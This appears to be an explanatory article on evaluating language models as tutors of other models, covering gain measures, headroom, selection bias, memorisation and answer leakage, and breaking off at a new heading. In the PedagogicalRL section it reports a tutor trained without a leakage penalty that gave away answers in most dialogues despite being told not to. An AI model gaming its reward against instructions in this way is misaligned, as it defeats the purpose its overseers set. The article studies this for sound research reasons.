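# Measuring whether one language model can teach another: how teacher-student evaluations separate teaching from student ability

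## What the evaluation measures and what it consists of

A teacher-student evaluation tests how well one language model can instruct another. The teacher model writes the instruction, and the student model receives it and takes a test. Researchers then compare the student's score with its score without instruction. Most language model benchmarks record only whether a model can solve problems itself. The ability to teach began to matter in practice once companies offered chatbots as tutors. Systems such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a research survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026).

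Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) print several of these exchanges in full in *EducationQ*. One concerns a multiple-choice law question about a wife who plans to shoot her abusive husband, takes out a $1,000,000 policy on his life, then changes her mind and confesses to him. The student model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, answered that she is guilty of attempted murder because she bought the policy. The correct option is that she is not guilty, because she never took a substantial step towards the killing. The teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first asked whether buying insurance is in itself a substantial step towards murder. The student model replied that it is only preparation and immediately switched to the correct option. Four more rounds followed, on whether a plan plus skill with firearms would be enough, on a hypothetical purchase of a gun, and on what the confession means in law. The student model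 then took the question again and got it right, which Shi and colleagues record as a gain of +1.

Besides the two models, the episode has a lesson (five rounds of dialogue), a test (the same question asked again) and a grader (a comparison with the answer key). The teacher model could read the question, the student model's reasoning and the verdict on that reasoning, but not the answer options. Other designs use different lessons, tests and graders, and these differences explain much of the disagreement between published results.

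The grader can undermine the rest of the evaluation if its answer key is wrong. In another of the printed dialogues, a salesman named Daniel earns $275.08 at a commission rate of 6.5%, and the student model has to work out his sales. The exact figure is 275.08 / 0.065 = $4,232, and the student model chose the nearest option, $4,230, but the answer key lists $4,243. Knowing only that the answer counted as wrong, the teacher model pressed the student model about rounding errors and suggested $4,242.50 as a possible sales figure. The student model wrote that 6.5% of this is $275.08 (it is $275.76) and changed its answer to $4,243. The evaluation also recorded this dialogue as a gain of +1, although the teacher model had talked the student model out of the best available answer.

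### Learning in context

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and on its context, the text available to it when it writes. In these evaluations, the student model's weights stay the same between its first answer and its second. The researchers place the transcript of the lesson in the student model's context and ask the question again. Shi and colleagues also include the first attempt. The lesson has no effect on the student model once the transcript is removed.

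That differs from most of what machine learning researchers call teaching. In distillation, engineers train a small model on text that a larger one has produced, so what the small model learns is stored in its weights. *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) used the words teacher, student and exam for a loop of this older sort. The teacher picked 10 sentences out of 100 in an artificial language, the researchers trained a fresh student on those 10 for a few hundred steps, and the student's exam score served as the teacher's reward.

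Because the student's weights don't change, every teacher model gets an identical student, and the researchers can run that student on the same question with and without the lesson as often as they like. No classroom study can do this, since a pupil can't forget a lesson on demand. But the student "learns" only in a loose sense. The evaluation measures how well it uses a conversation it can still read, and doesn't measure retention.

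### The gain as a difference of two probabilities

A language model usually answers with some randomness, so for each question it has a chance of being right rather than a fixed result. The gain is the difference that the dialogue makes to this chance:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_{q,d}\big[\,P(\text{correct} \mid q, d) - P(\text{correct} \mid q, c)\,\big]$$

Here *q* is a question, *d* is a dialogue that the teacher model and the student model held about it, and *c* is the student model's context in the comparison condition. In the no-instruction baseline, *c* is empty. The symbol in front of the bracket means an average over questions and dialogues. Dialogues are included because the teacher model would write a somewhat different lesson each time.

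Researchers estimate each probability with a solve rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Suppose the student model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 attempts without teaching, 8 of 10 after one dialogue with a teacher model, and 7 of 10 after another dialogue with the same teacher. The average solve rate with teaching is 0.75, compared with 0.6 without it, so the gain on that question is 0.15.

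A single answer before and a single answer after, as in the law episode, give a very rough estimate of the same thing. If a dialogue has no effect and the student model's chance of answering correctly is one half throughout, a quarter of the episodes will still show +1 and a quarter −1, by luck. So the law dialogue proves little by itself, however persuasive it reads, and the effect has to be judged from the average over many questions. Over 1,498 questions, the best teacher model in the study by Shi and colleagues turned 200 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 164 answers, or about 11 percentage points. A teacher model that turned 400 wrong answers right and 236 right answers wrong would have received the same score.

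The taught score is enough for someone who only wants the student model to do well, but as a measure of teaching it mixes several things. The first is what the student could already do. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a copy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 59.60% after being taught by the same model, while the weaker Mistral Nemo scored 42.42% with the same teacher. Before any lesson, the two students had scored 46.97% and 35.35%, so nearly 12 points of the roughly 17-point difference were there from the start.

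Subtracting the untaught score removes this part but not the others. A dialogue makes the student model write more. Its replies averaged 260 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so five rounds add roughly 1,300 tokens of working, about three times the length of an ordinary test answer. The student model would probably find some of its errors in that much extra working even without a teacher. The teacher's messages may also contain the answer or information about it. In the commission dialogue, the teacher model told the student model that its first choice had counted as wrong, which rules out an option on a multiple-choice test. The material a lesson is based on can also help by itself. In *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a student model's score rose from 60.53% to 64.90% when it read a bare list of topics, and to 68.16% with the best teacher model.

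Teaching, in the sense most people have in mind, is what remains after subtracting all of these effects. No single subtraction isolates it, so a reported gain means little unless the reader knows the comparison condition.

### Rating the messages instead

An easier way to judge a tutor is to grade what it wrote. *The AI Teacher Test* (Tack and Piech, 2022), an early example, took 52 moments from real online English lessons and had two models, Blender and GPT-3, write the teacher's next message. With the real teacher's message, this gave three candidate replies for each moment. Paid raters read the preceding conversation and two of the three replies, then said which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student, and which would help the student more.

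Tack and Piech used 4,782 comparisons to estimate the strength of every reply with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. If two replies have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). On helpfulness, the human teachers' strength was 0.75 higher than Blender's and 0.93 higher than GPT-3's, which means raters would prefer the human reply to Blender's about 68% of the time and to GPT-3's about 72% of the time.

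No student ever answered Blender or GPT-3, though. The models' replies were generated for conversations that had already taken place, so the "helps the student" ratings are predictions by people outside the conversation. In one case the student had correctly filled a gap in a sentence with "excitement". Blender's reply was praise for the word and a request for more like it. The real teacher said "ok good!" and set a new sentence with a new gap. Raters strongly preferred Blender's reply on all three questions. They may have been right, but a language teacher might well argue that new practice helps a learner more than warmth does, and the evaluation was not designed to test which reply helps more.

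Shi and colleagues provide a clearer example because they applied both kinds of measurement to the same dialogues. Two teacher models taught the same student model to answer a question about how a patent holder's lawyer secures a jury trial. Gemini 1.5 Pro guided it towards requesting a jury early, in the complaint, and the student model's answer went from wrong to right. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct digressed into grounds for appeal and the effects of a settlement, and the student model repeated its original mistake. GPT-4o graded the transcripts against a rubric and gave Gemini's dialogue 9 out of 10 for achieving the learning objective and Llama's 8.

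Such ratings carry some information about outcomes, but not enough to replace them. The same rubric showed a larger difference between the two teachers on adaptation to the student (9 against 6). When education experts read 50 pairs of dialogues, each with one success and one failure, they gave the successful dialogues 7.38 on average and the others 6.41. Ratings can also capture qualities that a test score misses, such as whether an explanation is honest or needlessly long. However, they do not reliably reveal a bad answer key. *EducationQ* presents the commission dialogue, which had a bad answer key, as an example of sophisticated questioning.

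### Judging explanations by what they do for a student

The idea of measuring the effect on a student came from research on explaining models' decisions. Researchers had many methods for highlighting the words that supposedly mattered to a decision, but different methods highlighted different words. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) proposed valuing an explanation by how much it improves a student's accuracy. The teacher was a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One student trained on reviews with the teacher's labels, and another was also given the highlighted words. Both then predicted the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. The value of the explanations was how much more accurate the second student was than the first.

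The important choice is to give students no explanations at test time. Pruthi and colleagues tried a deliberate cheat that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student who saw these highlights during the test could read off the answer. Under their protocol, the cheat did not help, and sometimes hurt. In one comparison, a student trained without explanations reached 91.5%, one trained with the cheating explanations reached 82.8%, and one trained with the best real method reached 93.9%. A small trial with 30 people in place of student models found no significant differences between methods.

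These students still learned by changing their weights. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) kept the models fixed and scored the student's answers against the correct answer rather than the teacher's. The student model answered each question after either writing its own explanation or reading the teacher model's, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, a small model scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% with a larger model's.

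Saha and colleagues also defined the utility of an explanation as the student model's confidence in the right answer with the teacher model's explanation, minus its confidence with its own. This is the gain from the formula above for one question and one message, and it varied widely between questions. When the researchers used the true utilities to choose which questions the teacher model should explain, the student model's accuracy reached 81%. Explaining every question gave only 63%, so for every 100 questions, the explanations must have turned about 18 right answers wrong and about 23 wrong answers right, a net gain of 5. The researchers also showed that a teacher model could reduce the student model's accuracy to chance by choosing to explain the questions where its explanations would do the most harm.

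Later work has taken two approaches. One continues to rate the tutor's messages, using benchmarks that score them for finding the mistake, giving guidance and so on. The other judges the tutor by the student's result, as *EducationQ* and *TeachBench* do. Some groups now also train tutors on that result; Adak and colleagues describe systems that earn a reward when a student model is likely to answer its next question correctly. Ratings remain far more common. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 49 have no stronger evidence than the quality of the teaching messages, and only 10 measured learning in people.

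### Why solving and teaching might come apart

Teaching needs its own evaluation because the best solver may not always be the best teacher. If it were, an ordinary benchmark would give the same ranking. Adak and colleagues point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often withholds it and points to the mistake. Teaching also requires diagnosing the student's mistake, and practice at solving problems gives little training in that. In the insurance question, a teacher must not only know the law of attempt but also notice that this particular student has confused preparation with a substantial step. *CLUES* (2022), a collection of classification tasks for which people wrote explanations, gave an early hint that solving and teaching differ. The best of these teachers often had near-perfect accuracy, but on many tasks their students did significantly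 worse.

A teacher model may also help with a problem it cannot solve, by asking a question that makes a student model recheck a faulty step, provided the student can repair it. It is less clear how much such a teacher can help. A teacher model that cannot tell a good step from a bad one will sometimes lead the student away from the right answer. When Saha and colleagues had the smaller of their two models explain things to the larger one, the larger model's accuracy fell steadily as the number of explanations grew.

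## Choosing the student model and the test questions

Researchers who compare teacher models keep the student's weights unchanged and use the same student instructions, answer format and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) with every teacher. The student's solve rate without teaching is then the same for all the teachers.

These settings should also match between the untaught test and the taught one, but they don't always. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained tutor models in a design called PedagogicalRL. For the untaught test, they told the student to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. After the dialogue, they told it to write a complete solution without missing any steps. If the second, longer instruction works better than the first, the difference counts as part of the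 gain. It probably raises every teacher's score by about the same amount, so the ranking of teachers is fairly reliable, but the size of the gains is less so.

A ranking of teachers based on one fixed student may not hold for another student. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one of their teachers by having it practise on a small student, Qwen3-1.7B. That student scored 52.0% with the trained teacher and 48.6% with the untrained version. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the trained teacher, scoring 33.1% compared with 37.5% with the untrained version.

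### Headroom

Headroom is the difference between a student's score without teaching and a perfect score. If a student already solves every question, it has no headroom, and every teacher will show a gain of zero. A student that fails every question has plenty of headroom, but if the questions are far too hard for it, no lesson will help, and the evaluation again can't distinguish good teachers from bad ones.

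An average score can hide both problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and reports an average accuracy of 58.7% on the unaltered problems, but accuracy on single problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%. A student that scores 50% without teaching may be unsure about every question, or it may always solve half of them and never the other half. A lesson has much more opportunity to help if the student is unsure.

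Because students and subjects differ in headroom, researchers sometimes divide the gain by it. The result is the normalized gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

A student that goes from 40% to 70% makes up 30 of the 60 points it was missing, and one that goes from 90% to 95% makes up 5 of 10. Both have a normalized gain of 0.5.

When all the teachers share one student and one set of questions, the normalized gain has the same denominator for each teacher, so normalizing can't change their ranking. It matters when comparing results across subjects or students. In the tests by Li and colleagues, lessons from Gemini 3 Pro raised the student's score from 60.53% to 67.71% in mathematics and from 77.38% to 82.58% in history. The plain gain is larger in mathematics (7.2 points against 5.2), but the normalized gain is larger in history (0.23 against 0.18).

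The normalized gain becomes unreliable when the student's starting score is high. On a test of 100 questions, one extra right answer adds 0.017 to the gain if the student started at 40% and 0.1 if it started at 90%, so a lucky guess changes the gain six times as much. Similarly, a fall from 90% to 85% gives −0.5, while a fall from 40% to 35% gives −0.08. The formula also works only if the student could earn every missing point. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, like the one for the commission question, a student that scores 90% may have nothing left to learn.

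### What researchers have chosen

Researchers can get usable headroom in two ways. The first is to take an existing test and look for a student of middling ability. Li and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for this reason, as did Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistants Overassist*. The latter paper's benchmark, INT-Bench, tests when a teacher model interrupts a student's reasoning. The second way is to start with the student and keep only questions of suitable difficulty for it.

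| Design | Student model | Test questions | Untaught solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chinese university entrance exam, seven subjects | 61% in mathematics, 72–80% in the others |
| Teo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, code debugging, brain teasers | 70%, 45%, 14% |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics problems that it solves 1–60% of the time | About 25% |
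| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics problems left after removing those it already solves | 36% |

The same student can be a good choice for one subject and a poor one for another. In INT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B has 86 points of headroom on brain teasers but only 30 in mathematics. Teo and colleagues also tried other students, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, but compared only how often and how early the teacher stepped in. Those hardly changed, but it is unclear whether the students' gains would also have been similar.

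Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues filtered questions from Big-Math, a large collection that gives a solve rate for each problem, based on 64 attempts by the same Llama model they used as the student. They kept problems with a single numerical answer and a solve rate between 1% and 60%. Most of these had solve rates of 1–10%. This leaves teachers plenty of room to improve the student's score, but the reported gains are for problems the student usually fails.

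### Teach2Eval: four weak students and 26 teachers

In *Teach2Eval*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four students instead of one. They wanted a measure of general ability that a model could not inflate by memorising test answers, and they drew on Richard Feynman's advice that explaining something in simple terms shows whether you understand it. The students were small models with one to two billion parameters each (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, MiniCPM 2B and InternLM2.5 1.8B), which follow instructions well but solve few problems by themselves.

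The test has 15,000 questions from 60 existing datasets, covering knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and several languages. Zhou and colleagues made them all multiple-choice, because free-text answers from such weak models are hard to grade. To get plausible wrong options, they had ten weak models answer each question repeatedly until there were about three different wrong answers. GPT-4o then edited the options into a consistent format.

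Each student first answers a question alone. The teacher judges whether the answer is right and writes guidance, and the student answers again. This happens three times. The teacher is given the whole exchange, but the student is given only its own last answer and the latest guidance. A teacher's main score is the students' final accuracy minus their initial accuracy, averaged over the four students. All models ran at temperature 0, which makes them give their most likely answer.

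Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the best of the 26 teachers, raising its students' scores by 10.07 points, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 9.84. GPT-4o raised them by 8.55 points, and the weakest teacher, Yi-1.5-6B, by 0.91. Teachers' own accuracy on the questions did not always predict these gains. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the highest accuracy (79.23%) but ranked eleventh as a teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 61.93% of the questions and raised its students' scores by 5.61 points, while Gemma 2 27B solved 70.38% and raised them by 1.89.

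The main result is that the teaching scores agreed with two public leaderboards more closely than the teachers' own accuracy on the questions did. The teaching scores had a Spearman's correlation (where 1 means an identical ranking) of 0.911 with the mathematics ranking of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and 0.923 with LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly renewed questions. The correlations for accuracy were 0.775 and 0.709. Zhou and colleagues wanted a proxy for general ability, so for them this is a success. The agreement is weaker evidence that the scores measure teaching as a separate skill, because a measure of teaching could reasonably rank models differently from a general leaderboard.

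Zhou and colleagues also dropped each student in turn and found almost the same agreement with the leaderboards (0.907–0.911 for Chatbot Arena). But any two of these groups of three share two students, so this doesn't show that a single student would have been enough. Guidance helped most on questions of medium difficulty, which supports the case for headroom. It is unclear whether the teacher sees the answer options. Zhou and colleagues write that it never does, yet the teacher prompt in their appendix includes them. Seeing the four options would make it easier for the teacher to work out the answer.

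### Choosing questions that the student has failed

If researchers test a teacher on questions the student has just got wrong, and also use those wrong answers as the student's score without teaching, they will find a gain even if nobody teaches anything.

Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 questions. It tries each one once and gets 30 right. The researchers keep the 70 it got wrong and record an untaught score of 0%. Then they ask those 70 questions again, with no lesson. The student still has a 30% chance on each, so it gets about 21 right, and its score rises from 0% to about 30%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where a result that was partly bad luck tends to be followed by a better one.

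The size of the false gain depends on how unsure the student is. If *p* is the true solve rate of a question, the expected score on a second attempt at the failed questions is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)}$$

In the example, the false gain is 0.21 / 0.7, or 30 points. If the student had a 60% chance of solving each question in one half of the test and no chance on the rest, its solve rate would still be 30%, but the false gain would be 0.12 / 0.7, or 17 points. If the student always solved some questions and always failed the others, the false gain would be zero.

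Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve the problem. The student then tends to repeat its answer to an identical prompt, but a dialogue changes the prompt, which can change a nearly toss-up answer for no good reason. A secondary score in Teach2Eval may show this effect. It measures the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the first guidance, and even Yi-1.5-6B scored 9.34%. Yet its gain over all questions after three rounds was below one point, because changes from right to wrong cancelled most of the improvement.

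The same reasoning appears outside teaching. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026), a base model solved 393 of 491 mathematics problems alone, and a method built around it solved 72 of the remaining 98. The paper credits all 72 to the method because the base model had failed them, but the base model would probably have solved some of them on a second attempt.

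The remedy is to choose the questions with one set of samples and measure the untaught score with another. In the example, the researchers would ask the same 70 questions again without a lesson and use the resulting 30% as the baseline. Xu and colleagues did something similar. After removing the problems their student could already solve, they sampled eight new unaided answers to each remaining problem, and 36% of these were right. With their untrained teacher, the student scored 48.6%. Assuming that the student could solve none of the remaining problems would have made the gain appear to be almost 49 points instead of about 12.

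Researchers who can't collect extra samples can split the ones they have. *Forty Questions* (2026), a study of how to recognise a language model from its one-word answers, chose the most revealing questions on half of the samples and scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same in both halves, so the choice depended a good deal on chance.

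More samples per question also reduce the bias. With 64 attempts, as in PedagogicalRL, a problem with a true solve rate of 65% still has about a one in five chance of falling under the 60% limit, but its recorded rate would then be only about 8 points too low on average. For very hard problems, the recorded rate is too high instead. A problem that the student solves 1% of the time is included only if at least one of the 64 attempts succeeds, so its recorded rate is at least 1.6%.

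The way researchers average their results can also introduce selection. Teo and colleagues counted the gain only on questions where the teacher intervened. Teachers that followed the student's reasoning as it unfolded intervened 90% of the time, with an average gain of 20 points. Teachers that were first told whether the final answer was right intervened 54% of the time, nearly always after a failure, with an average gain of 30 points. Teo and colleagues conclude that the additional information makes interventions more effective. But a teacher that intervenes only after failures has almost no chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, and any lucky second attempt raises its average gain. Over all questions, the gains are about 18 points (0.90 × 20) and 16 points (0.54 × 30), so information about the outcome seems mainly to have reduced unnecessary interventions.

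Fresh samples correct the baseline, but the questions are still a selected group. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the researchers picked problems partly because models had failed them. The paper notes that new samples don't undo this selection and that its results hold only for the five families of problems tested. Likewise, a gain on problems with solve rates of 1–60% may not hold for an ordinary homework sheet.

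### Questions the student may remember

Language models train on text from the internet, which includes many published tests, so a model may have already seen the questions it is tested on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked for this by giving models the beginnings of test questions and asking for the rest. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. INT-Bench takes its mathematics questions from the same set, and its student is a general-purpose model from the same Qwen2.5 family. The student's score of 70.4% without teaching may therefore partly reflect memorization.

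A teacher usually looks less useful when the student has memorised some of the test answers. For example, if a student has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a lesson raises its solve rate on the other 60 from 50% to 70%, its total score rises from 70% to 82%. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 20 for a student that had memorised none. (The normalized gain is 0.4 in both cases, which is an argument for reporting it.) *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of memorisation in all four models tested, and offers this as an explanation for the modest effect of its reasoning methods on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. Memorisation can also make a teacher look more useful, because a hint could remind the student of a solution it has seen before, and the evaluation would count this as successful teaching.

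Dropping questions that the student almost always solves removes many of the memorised ones, so the 60% limit in PedagogicalRL also helps here. Altering the questions is more thorough. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* kept the wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but redefined the arithmetic operators, and the signs of memorisation disappeared.

Memorisation by the teacher is less of a concern. Zhou and colleagues trained six models on 3,000 correct answers to their test questions. Most then scored higher on those questions but became worse teachers, while the two strongest models hardly changed.

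### What multiple-choice tests do to the baseline

On questions with four options, a student that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so a lesson that teaches it every answer can raise its score by at most 75 points. The normalized gain corrects for this, at least if the student guesses evenly. If the student can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing, and its guesses on the rest are right with chance *c*, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and the factor (1 − *c*) cancels when the gain is divided by the headroom.

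Guessing also inflates scores that count a question as correct if any one of many attempts is right. Li and colleagues found that their untaught student got 97.59% of the mathematics questions right at least once in 64 attempts, and they took this as an estimate of the ability that teaching could bring out. But the questions come from a multiple-choice collection. With four options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 64 attempts more than 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶⁴), so the figure shows very little about what the student could learn.

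Many weak models don't guess evenly among the answer choices. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that scored 22.97% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, about what random guessing would produce. It had answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. After further training, it chose "A" only 6,801 times. If a student has this habit, a conversation that merely breaks it may raise the student's score, and the gain will look like the result of teaching.

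A sample dialogue from Teach2Eval contains a milder case. The student has to add up four people's cookies, and the right answer is option C, 298. After one hint, it calculates 298 but writes "B. 318". The teacher points out that the total is right but the chosen option is wrong, and the student switches to C. That switch counts as a gain, though the student had already solved the problem.

Teach2Eval uses mistakes made by ten models as wrong options, and two of its four students, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, were among those ten. The wrong options therefore include errors that these students are especially likely to make, which lowers their scores without teaching and leaves more for a teacher to correct. Open-ended questions avoid these problems if a program can check the answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues require a single number, and for mathematics Teo and colleagues use algebra software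 that accepts any equivalent form of the right answer.

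## Controlling what the teacher knows and reveals

A teacher model can produce the largest possible gain without teaching anything, by stating the answer. Suppose a student solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, and the teacher then writes "The answer is 6,561." This message is still in the student's context during the test, so the student can copy the number and get 8 out of 8. The gain is 75 percentage points, which is all of the student's headroom.

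Answer leakage occurs when the teacher's messages contain the answer, or so much of it that the student need only copy. It happens without any intent to cheat. In INT-Bench, Teo and colleagues found that teacher models tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints. Researchers therefore limit what the teacher knows or what it may write, and some also report how often the teacher leaked the answer.

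### Limiting what the teacher knows

The surest way to keep the teacher from giving away answers is to hide the test questions from it. TeachBench, by Li and colleagues, gives the teacher only a list of topics. The teacher can then leak an answer only by accident, for instance if it remembers an exam question from its training data and uses it as an example. But it also can't discuss the student's mistakes on questions it hasn't seen, so the evaluation measures something closer to lecturing than to tutoring.

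On a multiple-choice test, researchers can show the teacher the question but hide the answer options, as in EducationQ. The teacher then can't write "choose C", but it can still work out the answer and state it in its own words. If it wrote "she never took a substantial step, so she isn't guilty" for the law question about the insurance policy, any student able to match that sentence to an option could answer correctly.

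A teacher that knows whether the student's answer was right can leak through that knowledge alone. Take a student that guesses at random among four options and is right 25% of the time. If the teacher's only message is that the guess was wrong, the student can drop that option and choose among the other three. Its expected score rises to 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50%. A second verdict takes it to 75% and a third to 100%. The teacher need not even mention the verdict. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, call on the teacher only after a wrong answer, so a student could infer from any message that it should change its answer. (Most of their questions are open-ended, and ruling out one answer is worth much less there.)

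Researchers can also withhold the reference solution. In their main experiments, Cupiał and colleagues give the teacher neither the answer nor the solution, partly because smaller models tend to repeat what they are given. They had another language model check the teachers' messages for leaks on olympiad mathematics and linguistics puzzles. At most 5% of messages leaked, and the rate was lowest for teachers without the answer. But this rate is per message, and a dialogue with ten attempts can contain nine teacher messages. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of such dialogues would contain a leak (1 − 0.95⁹).

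Withholding the solution does little to stop a teacher that can solve the problem from giving away the answer. In PedagogicalRL (Dinucu-Jianu et al.), the tutor never receives the solution, but the model it was trained from solves 66% of the problems by itself, while the student solves about 25%. If that model stated its answers and the student copied them, the student's solve rate would rise by about 41 points, to about 66%.

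### Limiting what the teacher may write

The simplest control is to instruct the teacher, in its prompt, not to reveal the answer. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that this isn't reliable when a frustrated student presses a capable model, and describes a programming tutor with further controls. A conventional program decides at each turn how far up an eight-rung ladder of help the tutor may go. A detector then removes any solution code from the reply, and a second language model checks risky replies before the student sees them.

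A filter like this stops a teacher from raising the student's score by leaking the answer, but only when it detects the leak. The filter in Sherpa, for example, blocks messages that state the final answer but allows worked steps, so a teacher could work through the whole problem except the last line. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that some tutors with little or no penalty for leaking stated solutions outright, while others left the student only a trivial sum, such as "2+3=?".

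PedagogicalRL instead lets the message through and penalises the teacher for it during training. Its published results also show how the gain changes as the penalty grows.

### PedagogicalRL: gain against leakage

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a tutor. For each problem, the tutor held eight separate dialogues with the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Either model could open the dialogue, which lasted at most 16 turns. Training then made the tutor more likely to produce the responses it gave in dialogues that earned higher rewards than the others on the same problem.

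The first part of the reward, *r*sol, is the student's solve rate after the dialogue. To measure it, a program checks the final number in each of *K* = 8 sampled solutions.

The second part comes from a judge, the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which reads the whole dialogue under two sets of instructions. One asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or solved key steps without involving the student. The other concerns style, and rejects dialogues in which the tutor talks too much, switches language or sounds unnatural. The judge gives two verdicts under each set. If all four are favourable, *r*ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Apart from small terms for format and length, the total reward is

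$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where *λ* (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected dialogue. Suppose one dialogue guides the student to 6 correct answers out of 8 and the judge accepts it, so its reward is 0.75. Another states the answer and gets 8 out of 8, but the judge rejects it. With *λ* = 0, the second dialogue earns 1 and wins. With *λ* = 0.5, it earns 0.5 and loses. Once *λ* reaches 1, no rejected dialogue can earn more than an accepted one, even if the student fails every time after the accepted dialogue.

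Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 problems held out of training. They used Gemma3-27B, a judge from a different model family, to decide which dialogues leaked the solution. They rated teaching quality with Ped-RM, a model trained to score tutors' replies, which they had not used in training. The tutors in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are useful for seeing how the three measures relate but are of little use for judging current models.

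| Teacher | Gain (points) | Dialogues that leak | Quality score (Ped-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0% | 1.8 |
| Trained tutor, *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| Trained tutor, *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained tutor, *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
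| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, training raised the tutor's gain from 11.3 to 36.2 points and tripled its leakage. The prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer throughout, so the reward evidently outweighed the instruction. The gain is also close to the 41 points that the untrained model could have produced by stating its own answers.

Gain, leakage and quality rank these teachers differently. DeepSeek V3 has the highest gain and one of the lowest quality scores. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model built for tutoring, leaks least and has the best quality score, but its gain is the smallest. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that the model withholds too much from students who need direct help. Its gain is also only 4.3 points, so the change in the student's test instructions, described in the previous section, could account for some or all of it. Lower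 leakage doesn't always come with higher quality. Qwen2.5-72B leaks twice as often as the untrained 7B model but has a better quality score.

Improving a teacher on one measure sometimes means losing on another, but many teachers are far from having to make that trade-off. SocraticLM, an older model fine-tuned on tutoring dialogues, does worse than the tutor with *λ* = 1.5 on all three measures. Leakage also doesn't fall steadily as the penalty increases. It was 10.6% at *λ* = 0.75, rose to 18.4% at *λ* = 1 and fell to 5.4% at *λ* = 1.5, so chance differences between training runs probably matter too. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor only on the judge's verdicts, with no reward for the student's success. It leaked in 3.4% of dialogues and its quality score of 3.9 was as good as that of the tutor with *λ* = 0.75, but its gain was only 7.6 points. The two tutors would have seemed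 about equally good to someone who saw only leakage and quality.

Xu and colleagues later repeated the PedagogicalRL training with a newer teacher, Qwen3-8B, and tested it behind their answer filter. With a student for which this was the only filter, the solve rate was 63.0%, compared with 53.2% for the untrained teacher and 36% without teaching. So the training can help even when the teacher can't state final answers. The researchers also found some evidence against penalties. Their filters normally just block unsuitable messages. When they added a penalty of 0.5 for each blocked message, the teacher's average on the teaching tasks of MathTutorBench, a benchmark of tutoring skills that uses Ped-RM, fell from 79.2% to 66.0%. But the penalty also covered messages that failed a second filter for teaching style, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from penalising leaks.

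### Is a worked step a leak?

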